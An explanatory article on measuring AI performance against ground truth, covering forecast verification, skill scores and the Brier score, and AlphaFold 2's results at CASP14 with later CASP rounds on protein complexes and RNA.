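# Measuring AI above human level where scores are checked against reality: protein structures, weather and forecasting questions

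## What it means to score a prediction against reality

In some tests of artificial intelligence (AI), a system submits a prediction before anyone taking part knows the answer. The organisers later score the prediction by how far it is from what a laboratory measured or what actually happened. People can enter the same tests and be scored on the same scale.

The best-known cases come from three fields. In structural biology, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a blind test held every two years since 1994, compares predicted protein shapes with shapes that laboratories have determined by experiment. In meteorology, weather services check their forecasts of temperature, wind and hurricane tracks against observations. In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems assign probabilities to questions about public events, such as whether a parliament will pass a law by a given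 date, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcome is known. How AI compares with people differs by field. Interpreting the scores correctly requires a few ideas that meteorologists and statisticians worked out decades before AI systems entered these contests.

### Scores set by people and scores set by measurement

Many familiar measures of performance are human-relative, meaning that they compare a contestant with other contestants. Examples include ranks, win rates and the peer scores that some forecasting platforms use to compare a forecaster with others who answered the same question. Such scores work well when the contestants are close in ability. But if two chess programs win every game against human players, both have a 100% win rate, even if one is much stronger. Programmers can have the two programs play each other, but the result then no longer compares either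 program with human players.

Grades from human judges have a related weakness. A judge who picks the better of two proofs or essays can reward only the differences they can see, so the grades tend to stop measuring improvement somewhere near the judges' own level of competence.

If a forecast puts tomorrow's high at 24 °C and the thermometer reads 27, the error is 3 degrees, regardless of what anyone else predicted. If the best human forecasters miss by 2 degrees on average, a system that misses by 1.5 has passed them, and a later system that misses by 1.0 has improved by another half a degree.

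Organisers can always turn measured errors into a ranking, and often do, because a ranking is easy to report. But the ranking doesn't show how far apart the errors were, so a narrow win looks the same as a large one.

### Ground truth, ceilings and irreducible error

The ground truth is the measurement or outcome that serves as the answer, and it can itself contain error. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by a working group of meteorologists, lists several sources of error: faults in the instruments, sampling (a rain gauge measures rain at one spot, while the forecast may cover a district), and the processing that converts raw observations to the same scale as the forecast. According to the site, people usually ignore these errors, "rightly or wrongly", and can do so without much harm as long as the errors in the forecasts are much larger.

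Measurement error matters more as predictions get better. With a thermometer accurate to half a degree, we can easily tell a miss of 5 degrees from a miss of 3, but we can't tell a miss of 0.3 from a miss of 0.2 on a single day. Averaging over many days reduces the random part of the thermometer's error, but not a constant bias.

A score's ceiling is the point past which it can't improve, even if the system does. Error in the ground truth can create a ceiling, and the scale can too. For example, GDT_TS, the score CASP uses for a protein's backbone, has a maximum of 100.

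Irreducible error also limits how well a predictor can score. It is the error that would remain even for the best possible predictor with the information available. For example, nobody can expect to call more than half of fair coin tosses correctly. A new satellite or opinion poll can lower the irreducible error by adding information, even if nobody reasons better.

A scale of error extends past the best human score and ends at the score of the best possible predictor. That limit is harder to find than the best human score because nobody has observed such a predictor, so researchers have to estimate it.

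### The human baseline

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people, using specified tools, reached on the same measure as the AI. It depends on which people were chosen and the conditions they worked under.

A forecast score combines a lot of information, as the everyday work of a weather office shows. *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification* (Brooks and Doswell, 1996) checked 590 forecasts of the daily high temperature in Oklahoma City from 1993 and 1994. It compared local forecasters at the US National Weather Service with two statistical products based on weather models, the plain average of those two, and persistence, the rule that today's high will equal yesterday's.

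| Forecast | Mean absolute error (°F) | Root-mean-square error (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 6.62 | 9.16 |
| First model product | 3.35 | 4.48 |
| Second model product | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Average of the two products | 3.04 | 4.04 |
| Human forecasters | 2.80 | 3.80 |

The human forecasters ranked first, with a score of 2.80, but they had guidance from the models. They also issued their forecasts eight or nine hours after the starting time of the model runs, so they could use newer observations. These data don't show what the forecasters would have scored on their own.

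Averaging forecasts also improves accuracy, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The average of the two products beat them by 0.31 and 0.34 degrees, a larger gain than the 0.24 degrees by which the human forecasters then beat the average. Pooling people's forecasts helps for the same reason. A tournament can score its forecasters individually or score the median of their forecasts on each question. The median is usually harder to beat, so an AI system may do better than the typical forecaster in a group and still do worse than the group's median.

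The choice of error measure can change which model product ranks higher. The first model product was slightly better than the second by mean absolute error but worse by root-mean-square error, which squares each miss before averaging and so gives large misses more weight.

A human baseline also depends on what the forecasters were trying to do and how much time they had. At an airport, unforecast fog may do far more harm than a false alarm, and according to *Forecast verification*, forecasters can be justified in deliberately predicting such a rare event too often. A score built on squared errors penalises that harshly, so a baseline made from those forecasts would underrate what the forecasters knew. A specialist with a week for one question will also set a different baseline from a duty forecaster with ten minutes.

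### Skill scores

A raw score does not show how hard the task was. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) treats this episode as a landmark in the history of forecast verification. Finley's percentage counted every correct forecast of "no tornado" as a success. Tornadoes are rare, so forecasting "no tornado" every time would also have scored very high. The effect is smaller for rain. *Forecast verification* gives a made-up year of daily rain forecasts in which 83% are correct, but it stayed dry on 260 of the 365 days, so forecasting "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time.

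Meteorologists deal with this by comparing the forecast with a reference forecast that takes little or no skill, such as persistence or the long-term average for the date. For errors where zero is perfect, the formula is:

Skill score = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the reference forecast)

If a forecast has an error of 60 and the reference has an error of 100, the skill score is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, meaning the forecast's error is 40% lower than the reference's. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means the forecast was worse. A score of 1 is usually impossible because some error is irreducible. If 30 of those 100 units were irreducible, the best possible score would be 0.70, and a system scoring 0.40 would have achieved more than half of the possible improvement.

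A skill score means little unless its reference is stated, because the result depends heavily on the reference. The forecasters in Oklahoma City had a skill score of 0.58 against persistence but 0.08 against the average of the two model products, for the same 590 forecasts.

### The Brier score and honest forecasts

The error in a predicted temperature or atom position is its distance from the measured value. A forecast of an event is a probability, which is scored against whether the event happened. The usual score for such forecasts comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier was worried about grading schemes that tempted forecasters into "playing the system" by forecasting what would score well instead of what they thought would happen, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so.

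The Brier score codes the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and takes the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern figure.)

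Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening. The table shows the penalty she should expect, given that belief, if she states 80% or a different number. It compares the Brier score with a simpler rule, where the penalty is the size of the difference between forecast and outcome.

| Stated probability | Brier penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it does not | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain difference |
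|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, she does best under the Brier score by saying 0.8, but under the plain difference between forecast and outcome she does best by claiming certainty. A score is proper if stating one's true belief minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. Wilson (2008) notes that linear scores such as the plain difference are simple but not proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives the general theory and lists the Brier score as strictly proper.

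A little algebra shows why squaring works. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero when p equals q. The first term does not contain p, so no choice of forecast can reduce it. If q is the best probability that the available information supports, q(1 − q) is the irreducible error for that question. For q = 0.8 it is 0.16. The average irreducible error is much higher in a tournament of questions with probabilities near 50% than in one of near-certainties, and a forecaster's Brier score can fall below that average only by luck.

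This is also why Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Someone who gives 1% to events that happen 1% of the time will average about 0.01 without knowing anything about the individual cases. Gneiting and Raftery write that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Skill scores help adjust for difficulty, but they are generally not proper even when the underlying score is. For skill scores based on the Brier score, though, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

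Brier tried his score on ten actual rain forecasts, which averaged 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.21, so the forecaster's skill score against that reference was about 0.55. The constant forecast benefits from hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, rain became more frequent as the stated probabilities rose, but its frequency did not match them, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. The average score alone would not reveal this fault. A forecaster can lose points through such poor calibration, or by never moving far from the average rate and so failing to tell wet days from dry ones.

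### What to ask of each case

Whenever AI and people are scored on the same scale, we need to ask which people the AI was compared with, whether it outscored them, and what we can learn from the score after that.

A comparison with humans should state who the people were, what tools and how much time they had, and whether the score is for individuals or a pool. Sometimes there is no human score in the strict sense, for example when the AI is compared with a physics-based model, which people built but which calculates its predictions.

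Whether the system passed the mark is partly a statistical question. The system and the baseline it is compared with must have predicted the same things before the answers were known, and made enough predictions that luck does not explain the gap in their scores. This is harder with rare events, because a few outcomes can decide the comparison.

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three senses in which a forecast can be good: it can match the forecaster's own judgement, match the observations, or benefit someone making a decision. A proper score measures the match with observations and gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, but showing that a forecast benefits anyone takes separate evidence. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always accurate but of little use to anyone. Brooks and Doswell left open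 how much the forecasters' last 0.24 °F of accuracy benefited the people of Oklahoma City.

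## AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 in 2020

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the amino acid sequence from a gene is fast, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) put the number of proteins with a known structure at around 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences. Their company, DeepMind in London, built AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In 2020 it finished far ahead of every other entrant in CASP14, the 14th round of CASP.

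### How CASP keeps the answers hidden

CASP depends on laboratories that have just solved a structure, or are about to, and have not made it public. The organisers collect these proteins as targets and release only their amino-acid sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to submit predicted structures, called models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. An entrant can submit five models of a target and marks one as its first choice. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. Under the rules in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026), assessors can't compete in the parts they judge.

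Keeping the answers secret matters especially for neural networks, because a network trained on the public archive of protein structures could otherwise reproduce an answer from its training data.

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, counted 97 research groups from 19 countries and more than 67,000 predictions in the 2020 round. Laboratories supplied 52 structures in time for the assessment. Forty-two came from X-ray crystallography, which reconstructs a molecule from the X-rays its crystals scatter. Seven came from cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which images frozen molecules, and three from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which here measured proteins in solution.

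Assessors divide many proteins into domains, parts of the chain that fold more or less independently, and score each domain separately. There were 96 scoring units in 2020, although the official ranking covers 92 and the error figures from Jumper and colleagues cover 87. Assessors also sort targets by difficulty. An easy target closely resembles a protein whose structure is already known, which a predictor can use as a template. The hardest targets, called "free modelling" targets, have no detectable relative among the known structures. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a newly solved structure picked at random is on average easier to predict than most CASP targets.

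### The GDT_TS score

CASP's main score, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), measures how well a model reproduces the protein's backbone. Each amino acid in the chain, or residue, counts through a single backbone atom, its alpha carbon. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and finds what percentage of these atoms it can bring within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The score is the mean of the four percentages:

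GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

If 70% of a model's residues lie within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and 100% within 8 Å, the score is (70 + 85 + 95 + 100) ÷ 4 = 87.5.

One badly placed stretch can dominate the root-mean-square deviation, the more familiar measure. If 95 residues in a chain of 100 sit 0.5 Å from their true positions and a loose tail of five sits 20 Å away, the root-mean-square deviation is about 4.5 Å, which would make the model look poor. GDT_TS for the same overlay is 95, because the tail lowers the score only by its own five residues. GDT_TS therefore suited the years when most models were partly wrong.

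GDT_TS reaches its maximum once every residue is within 1 Å, so it can't measure any improvement beyond that. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes a stricter variant, GDT_HA, which halves the cutoffs to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If 40% of the residues in the first example were within 0.5 Å, its GDT_HA would be 72.5.

According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the overall fold is usually right in models scoring above 50. A score of 80 corresponds to a root-mean-square deviation of roughly 2.5 Å, and 90 to roughly 1.5 Å. They regard models scoring above 90 as competitive with experiment.

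### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

AlphaFold 2 starts from the target's sequence, a collection of related sequences from other organisms and, where they exist, a few known structures of related proteins. The related sequences help predict shape because, as *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even when they are far apart in the chain. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and one covering all pairs of amino acids in the target, and it passes information between the two through 48 successive blocks. Some steps work on three amino acids at a time, because the three distances between them must be possible in a single three-dimensional shape. A second part of the network then builds the structure. It treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece, starts all of them at the same point, and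 moves and rotates them into place. The network repeats the whole process on its own output to refine the structure, and it estimates its likely error at each amino acid. DeepMind trained it on public structures released up to April 2018, then trained it again on those structures plus the confident predictions from a set that an earlier version had made for about 350,000 other sequences.

### What AlphaFold 2 scored

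AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 across the 92 ranked domains, counting the best of its five models for each domain. It scored above 90 on 58 domains and above 70 on 87.

In *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (2021), Kinch, Pei and colleagues assessed each entrant's first-choice model for each of the 38 hardest targets.

| Models of the hardest targets | Mean GDT_TS |
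|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | 84.6 |
| Best model from any other group, 2020 | 66.5 |
| Best model from any automatic server, 2020 | 61 |
| Best models in the previous round, 2018 | 62 |

The second and third rows use the best model for each target, chosen after the fact, so they are harder to beat than a single group's score. No single group scored 66.5, which is a composite of all AlphaFold 2's rivals. AlphaFold 2 still led it by 18 points and came first on all but two of the 38 targets. The 2018 figure comes from a different set of proteins, so the comparison with it is only approximate.

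Jumper and colleagues measured the error directly in ångströms. They left out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each domain, which keeps a loose tail from dominating the result. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16), and the next best group's was 2.8 Å (2.7 to 4.0). AlphaFold 2's error was therefore about two-thirds lower, a skill score of about 0.66 with the next best group as the reference. When they counted all atoms, including the side chains that branch off the backbone, the errors were 1.5 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 3.5 Å for the next best group.

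In the rounds before 2018, the best models were good for proteins with close known relatives and much worse for the rest. When Kryshtafovych and colleagues plotted the best GDT_TS for each target against its difficulty, the trend line for 2018 stayed above 60 even for the most difficult targets, which was a major advance. The line for 2020 fell only from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the most difficult. DeepMind had also led in 2018, with a completely different system. Other groups were improving quickly too, and by 2020 their automatic servers had roughly caught up with the best results of 2018.

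To test whether AlphaFold 2 was only finding and copying similar structures, Kinch and colleagues compared each target with the most similar structure already known. Like persistence in weather forecasting, this baseline shows the score available from repeating something already observed. AlphaFold 2's prediction was closer to the target than the closest known structure was in all 38 cases. For one protein of 404 residues, the prediction scored 92.7 on a related 0 to 100 similarity measure, while the closest known structure scored 15.3.

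CASP14 tested a small sample of proteins, so Jumper and colleagues also ran the network on a larger set of structures released after its training data ended. For 3,144 chains without a close relative in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This error was measured over whole chains, so it includes mistakes in how domains are positioned relative to each other. Because laboratories had already published the structures, the test wasn't blind like CASP, but the result makes it unlikely that AlphaFold 2 did well at CASP14 only because of which proteins were chosen.

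Two of AlphaFold 2's three lowest-scoring targets were NMR structures, where the protein's flexibility or errors in the experimental structure may explain part of the disagreement with the prediction. The third was one unit of a bacterial flagellum, in which part of each chain tucks into its neighbour. The CASP organisers had not told entrants how the units fit together, and AlphaFold 2 predicted the chain as if it stood alone. It got the overall fold right but misplaced the part that tucks into the neighbouring chain.

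Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the problem of computing structure from sequence was solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins". They also reported two objections to calling the protein folding problem solved. First, AlphaFold 2 relies on the sequences of related proteins, which a real protein doesn't need in order to fold. On the hardest CASP14 targets, accuracy did not fall when there were fewer related sequences, but Jumper and colleagues found a substantial drop below about 30 related sequences on a larger set of proteins. The first objection therefore holds for proteins with few known relatives. Second, predicting the final shape doesn't explain how the chain folds into it. CASP14's scores can't settle that objection, because GDT_TS compares only final structures.

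### Who the human competitors were

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP's "human" category, according to *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). Human groups are teams of researchers who can use any software and intervene by hand, for example to choose between models or refine one, while servers must produce their models automatically. DeepMind's team made very few manual interventions during the round.

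AlphaFold 2 beat the best combination of specialists and software available in 2020, but CASP14 had no baseline for unaided people. Its human competitors were expert teams with three weeks, their own prediction programs and access to the models that the servers had already produced.

The difference between the expert teams and the automatic servers gives some idea of what the specialists added. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares several entrants by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar two whole structures are. Over 87 targets, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91. The leading expert team, BAKER, averaged 0.74, and the best server in the comparison, Zhang-Server, averaged 0.70. BAKER's lead over the server was much smaller than AlphaFold 2's lead over BAKER. In CASP's seventh round, fourteen years earlier, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues had already found the accuracy of servers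 converging toward that of human teams (*Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, 2007).

On the hardest targets, two servers from the Zhang laboratory ranked fifth and sixth, just ahead of the same laboratory's manual entry. Another manual group, FEIG-R2, refined Zhang-Server's models. It improved 21 of the 23 that already had roughly the right fold, by 5 GDT_TS points on average. But Kinch and colleagues found that most groups that selected and refined server models did worse than the best servers. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of human judgement, because the manual groups also had more time and often used different software.

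The other possible human comparison is with the experimentalist, whom the AI cannot outscore because the experimentalist's structure is the ground truth and would score 100 against itself. Even if a predicted structure were closer to the real protein than the published one, the difference between the two would lower its score.

The organisers use 90 as the mark for "competitive with experiment" because experimental errors make a score of 100 very unlikely, and in earlier rounds the trend lines for the best models levelled off at about 90 for the easiest targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues took that as roughly the limit to expect. This limit is inferred from past models, whereas a strict human baseline would need two laboratories to solve the same protein independently, with one structure scored against the other. The 2020 trend line starts at about 95, so 90 was not a hard limit.

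AlphaFold 2 has a clear advantage in speed. For a protein of 384 residues, one run of the network at its CASP14 settings takes about nine minutes on a single graphics processor, not counting the search for related sequences.

### Why the ranking exaggerates and then hides progress

CASP ranks its entrants by z-scores, which measure how far a model stands above or below the other models of the same target. CASP's *TS Analysis* sets out the procedure:

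1. For each target, take a group's GDT_TS, subtract the mean for all groups and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.
2. Remove any model more than two standard deviations below the mean.
3. Recalculate the z-scores from the models that remain.
4. Set anything below −2 to −2, so that one disaster doesn't ruin a group's total.

The organisers then add up each group's z-scores over the 92 domains. AlphaFold 2 totalled 244.0, an average of 2.65 per domain. BAKER came second with 90.8, an average of 0.99.

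GDT_TS depends only on the model and the experimental structure, but a z-score also depends on how the other entries scored. If a model scores 88 when the field averages 50 with a standard deviation of 15, its z-score is about 2.5. If the other groups improve to an average of 80 with a standard deviation of 8, the same model's z-score falls to 1. If they improve further to an average of 86 with a standard deviation of 1, its z-score rises to 2, although it is only two points above the average.

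AlphaFold 2's mean GDT_TS at CASP14 was about 88, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. In CASP's *groups analysis* for 2024, the leading entrant averaged 87.6, but its mean z-score was only 0.43, about a sixth of AlphaFold 2's. The targets differed between the two rounds, so we can't compare the averages exactly. But most of the drop in z-score must come from improvement in the rest of the field, which by then was using AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it.

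The total also counts a missing model as −2, so a group that submitted a single above-average model finished on −181.3. Zero on this scale is the average entrant, so AlphaFold 2's total of 244 against BAKER's 91 doesn't mean it was 2.7 times as accurate. Errors in ångströms start from a true zero and can be compared as ratios. AlphaFold 2's median error was about a third of its closest rival's.

Z-scores are still useful for ranking groups whose raw scores are nearly equal, but *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* notes that they highlight minor differences that may have little effect on normal use.

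A side project in 2020 showed how hard it can be to identify the best models without a measured structure to score against. The CASP community modelled ten proteins from the virus that causes COVID-19, whose structures were then unknown, and used a range of programs to estimate which models were most accurate. The estimates varied widely. Laboratories later solved two of the structures, and AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate. Only one program had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein. Many of these programs give higher scores to models that resemble the others. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that this method missed AlphaFold's models because they were so far from the consensus.

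### Structures that laboratories solved with the models

X-ray crystallography offers a demanding test of whether a model helps experimenters, which is a separate question from how it scores. The detector records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction, but not the phases, which describe how the scattered waves line up with one another. Crystallographers need the phases to calculate the molecule's shape. In molecular replacement, they fit a similar structure into the crystal by calculation and borrow approximate phases from it. The method usually fails if that structure is too inaccurate.

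Researchers used models from CASP14 to solve three difficult crystal structures and to derive a fourth atomic structure from a relatively low-resolution cryo-EM map. In a later test, Randy Read and colleagues found that all but two of the crystal targets they examined had a model good enough for molecular replacement.

A model also revealed a mistake in one of the experimental structures. The laboratory had matched part of the sequence to the wrong positions. The correction depended on which of two prolines (a type of amino acid) had a bend found in only about one proline in 15, and the model had put that bend in the right place.

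These four successes are too few to show how often the models help. They also complicate the scoring slightly, because the ground truth is no longer fully independent of the prediction if a laboratory uses a model to solve a structure and CASP then scores the same model against that structure. The laboratory's own data limit the problem, since a structure that started from a wrong model would fit the measured X-ray pattern poorly.

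## CASP from 2022 to 2026: what the test did after single proteins were nearly solved

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median above 90 out of 100 for single proteins on GDT_TS, CASP's main score, so repeating the same test could show little about which methods were improving. The organisers kept the single-protein test, but over the next three rounds they gave more of the experiment to problems where predictions still fell well short of the laboratory result. These include the shapes that proteins form with each other, with drug-like molecules and with RNA, a chemical relative of DNA.

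### The categories CASP dropped and added in 2022

CASP15, held in 2022, dropped three of the categories from 2020. Kryshtafovych, Antczak and colleagues (2023), in *New prediction categories in CASP15*, link the change to advances in modelling single proteins. The first category was predicting which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. Modellers had needed those contacts as a step towards the full structure, so a separate contest became pointless once a method could predict the full structure accurately. The second was refining an existing model, which is hard when that model is already about as close to the experiment as it can get. The third was estimating the accuracy of other groups' models of single proteins. AlphaFold 2 already supplied reliable error estimates with its own models.

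The organisers consulted their advisory board and surveyed the modelling community, then added four pilot categories: RNA structures, proteins bound to small molecules, accuracy estimates for complexes of several proteins, and ensembles, meaning the different shapes one molecule can take. For RNA they worked with RNA-Puzzles, a similar blind test that had run 22 challenges between 2010 and 2021 with about ten regular participants. The first joint round had 12 RNA targets and 25 research groups.

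### Single proteins in 2024

CASP16, in 2024, had 101 targets and more than 128,000 submissions from 110 research groups, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025). Early in the round, DeepMind opened a public server for AlphaFold 3, a successor to AlphaFold 2 that also models RNA and small molecules. Many entrants built on it.

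Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, judged the single-protein models. The main phase had 42 targets, which they divided into 74 units for scoring. For every unit, at least the best model had the right fold, and for most units nearly all groups produced a good model.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues found a small improvement in GDT_TS between 2020 and 2022 and almost none between 2022 and 2024. They think predictions for most proteins already match experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. Groups still improved, mainly by producing fewer bad models. AlphaFold 3 had the same median score as ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold 2, but a higher average. ColabFold scored more than 10 points below AlphaFold 3 on seven units, three of them from viruses.

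Large proteins caused most of the remaining trouble. The best model scored below 90 on 21 units, and only three of those came from targets with fewer than 500 residues. This is partly because the score, GDT_TS, depends on a single overlay of the whole structure, so a slight error in the angle between two parts of a long chain puts many distant residues out of place.

Other failures had more to do with biology. One target was a shortened piece of a viral protein. Most models gave the cut end the extended helix it would probably have in the full protein, but in the experiment it folded back against the rest of the chain. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the cut changed the fold. Four of the Wallner group's five models did resemble the experimental structure. In another target, most groups misplaced a loop that attaches to a partner protein and may take its shape only when it binds. A third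 target was an NMR structure with a flexible loop that models often predicted as a rigid helix. Yuan and colleagues think the helix may be a real alternative shape of the protein, in which case the score counted a partly correct answer as an error.

No group dominated CASP16 as DeepMind had dominated CASP in 2020. The highest-scoring entrant on GDT_TS was Yang-Server, an automatic server, although methods with human input had done better than servers for much of CASP's history. Most of the groups that described their methods used AlphaFold 2, and nearly half used AlphaFold 3. CASP16 therefore compared different ways of using AI, and we can't tell from its scores how far AI is ahead of specialists working without it.

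### Comparing one round with another

Every round uses new proteins, so a higher average score can mean better methods or easier targets. To separate the two, assessors run an older method on the new targets and compare its score with its score on the old ones. If the unchanged method scores higher on the new targets, they are easier for it.

Yuan and colleagues used ColabFold as this yardstick. Their scores are on GDT_HA, the stricter variant of GDT_TS.

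| GDT_HA on single proteins | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | 71.6 | 77.4 | +5.8 |
| ColabFold | 64.7 | 72.2 | +7.5 |
| Lead of the best models | 6.9 | 5.2 | −1.7 |

The best models gained 5.8 points, but ColabFold gained 7.5, so easier targets could account for the whole rise.

The best models had less room to lead in 2024 because ColabFold, the baseline, scored higher, so their smaller lead doesn't mean that methods got worse. A skill score adjusts for this by measuring the fraction of ColabFold's shortfall from 100 that the best models made up. In 2022 they made up 6.9 of 35.3 points, a skill score of 0.20. In 2024 they made up 5.2 of 27.8 points, a skill score of 0.19. By this measure, the best models' lead over ColabFold barely changed, but more groups beat ColabFold in 2024 than in 2022.

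The correction is imperfect because ColabFold's results can change if its developers update the software or the sequence databases it searches, and because targets that are easier for AlphaFold 2 aren't necessarily easier for a method that works differently.

### Complexes of several proteins

Many proteins do their work joined to others, and a predictor then has to place the chains correctly against each other as well as fold each one. CASP16 had 40 targets of this kind. One of the scores, ICS, looks at pairs of residues that touch across the boundary between two chains. It combines precision, the share of the model's contacts that are real, with recall, the share of the real contacts that the model contains:

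ICS = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model has 50 contacts and 40 of them are among the 60 in the experimental structure, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.67 and the score is 0.73.

The scores for complexes rose greatly in 2022, when groups adapted AlphaFold's methods to the problem. They rose much less in 2024, reaching a mean and median of about 0.8 for the best model of each target. Easier targets may again explain part of the 2024 rise. Nobody has measured the highest score that experimental error would permit for complexes, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think it is probably above 0.8.

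Scores varied widely around the average of 0.8. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* calls the problem unsolved, because even the leading groups reached high accuracy on only slightly more than half of targets. An earlier preprint of the same assessment classed more than 30% of targets as very hard, and each group got only about a quarter of those right.

The leading groups used AlphaFold but changed how they ran it. They searched more databases for related sequences and sometimes gave the network part of a protein instead of the whole chain. They also sampled heavily, running the network many times with different random starting points, because each run can produce a different structure. In 2022 the Wallner group had done well by also varying the aligned sequences, letting the network repeat its calculation more often and switching off parts of the network at random. Sampling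 was harder with AlphaFold 3 because its server accepted only 20 jobs a day from each account. Some users could get round this limit only by registering more accounts.

According to the assessment, the leading groups did significantly better than default AlphaFold 3. On contact accuracy, however, Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe the best group by that measure, Yang-Server again, as only slightly ahead of the AlphaFold 3 server. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* points out that all the manual groups had access to that server, so their lead measures what they could add to it.

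In 2024, CASP16 also made the task more realistic by at first withholding how many copies of each chain a complex contained, which a working scientist may not know. The organisers had given entrants this information in earlier rounds. For about 70% of the targets, many groups worked out the right numbers, usually from related complexes. Large assemblies, and targets that differed from their known relatives, remained difficult.

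### Choosing the best of one's own models

Heavy sampling only helps a group that can recognise its best structure. If one structure in 8,000 is excellent and the group submits another, the extra computing has gained nothing. The group chooses using a program's estimate of each structure's accuracy.

Most groups were poor at identifying their own best model in 2024. On complexes, the MULTICOM entries and Kiharalab led when the assessors counted each group's best model, but their lead over other strong groups shrank when only first-choice models counted. PEZYFoldings was notably better at putting its best model first. Yuan and colleagues found the same weakness on single proteins, although AlphaFold 3 was better than AlphaFold 2 at estimating its own errors.

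The organisers also ran something close to a direct test of whether a shortage of models was holding groups back. A team called MassiveFold generated about 8,040 models for each of many targets and gave them to every entrant. Accuracy did not generally rise, although some of the weaker groups improved. Fadini (2025), in *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16*, describes a related challenge in which entrants had to pick the best five models out of thousands. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the best specialised programs for estimating accuracy were largely effective at finding models with accurate interfaces, so the weakness in selecting models is due more to most groups' methods than to a limit on what is possible.

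### RNA

RNA is the clearest case where deep learning did not lead. The 2022 round had only 12 RNA targets, but the new methods did not seem effective on them yet. The 2024 round had 42, and the best deep-learning entries still did no better than traditional methods. Both kinds of method did badly on any RNA without a known relative to serve as a template. Vfold, a group that combined a traditional method with deep learning, scored highest, ahead of the AlphaFold 3 server.

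An RNA chain folds back on itself and forms pairs between its chemical units, called bases. Most are canonical pairs, which follow the usual matching rules and form the double-helical stretches, and methods predict them well. Non-canonical pairs don't follow these rules, and they often hold the rest of the structure in place. In one 2024 target, the closest model had nearly all the canonical pairs right but none of the six non-canonical ones, and it added one that wasn't there.

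A score that counted only canonical base pairs would have ranked the much worse of two models of a small RNA from 2022 higher. The worse model reproduced every canonical pair but no non-canonical ones, and its root-mean-square deviation from the experimental structure was 9.90 Å. The better model missed 7% of the canonical pairs but reproduced 39% of the non-canonical ones, and its deviation was 2.25 Å.

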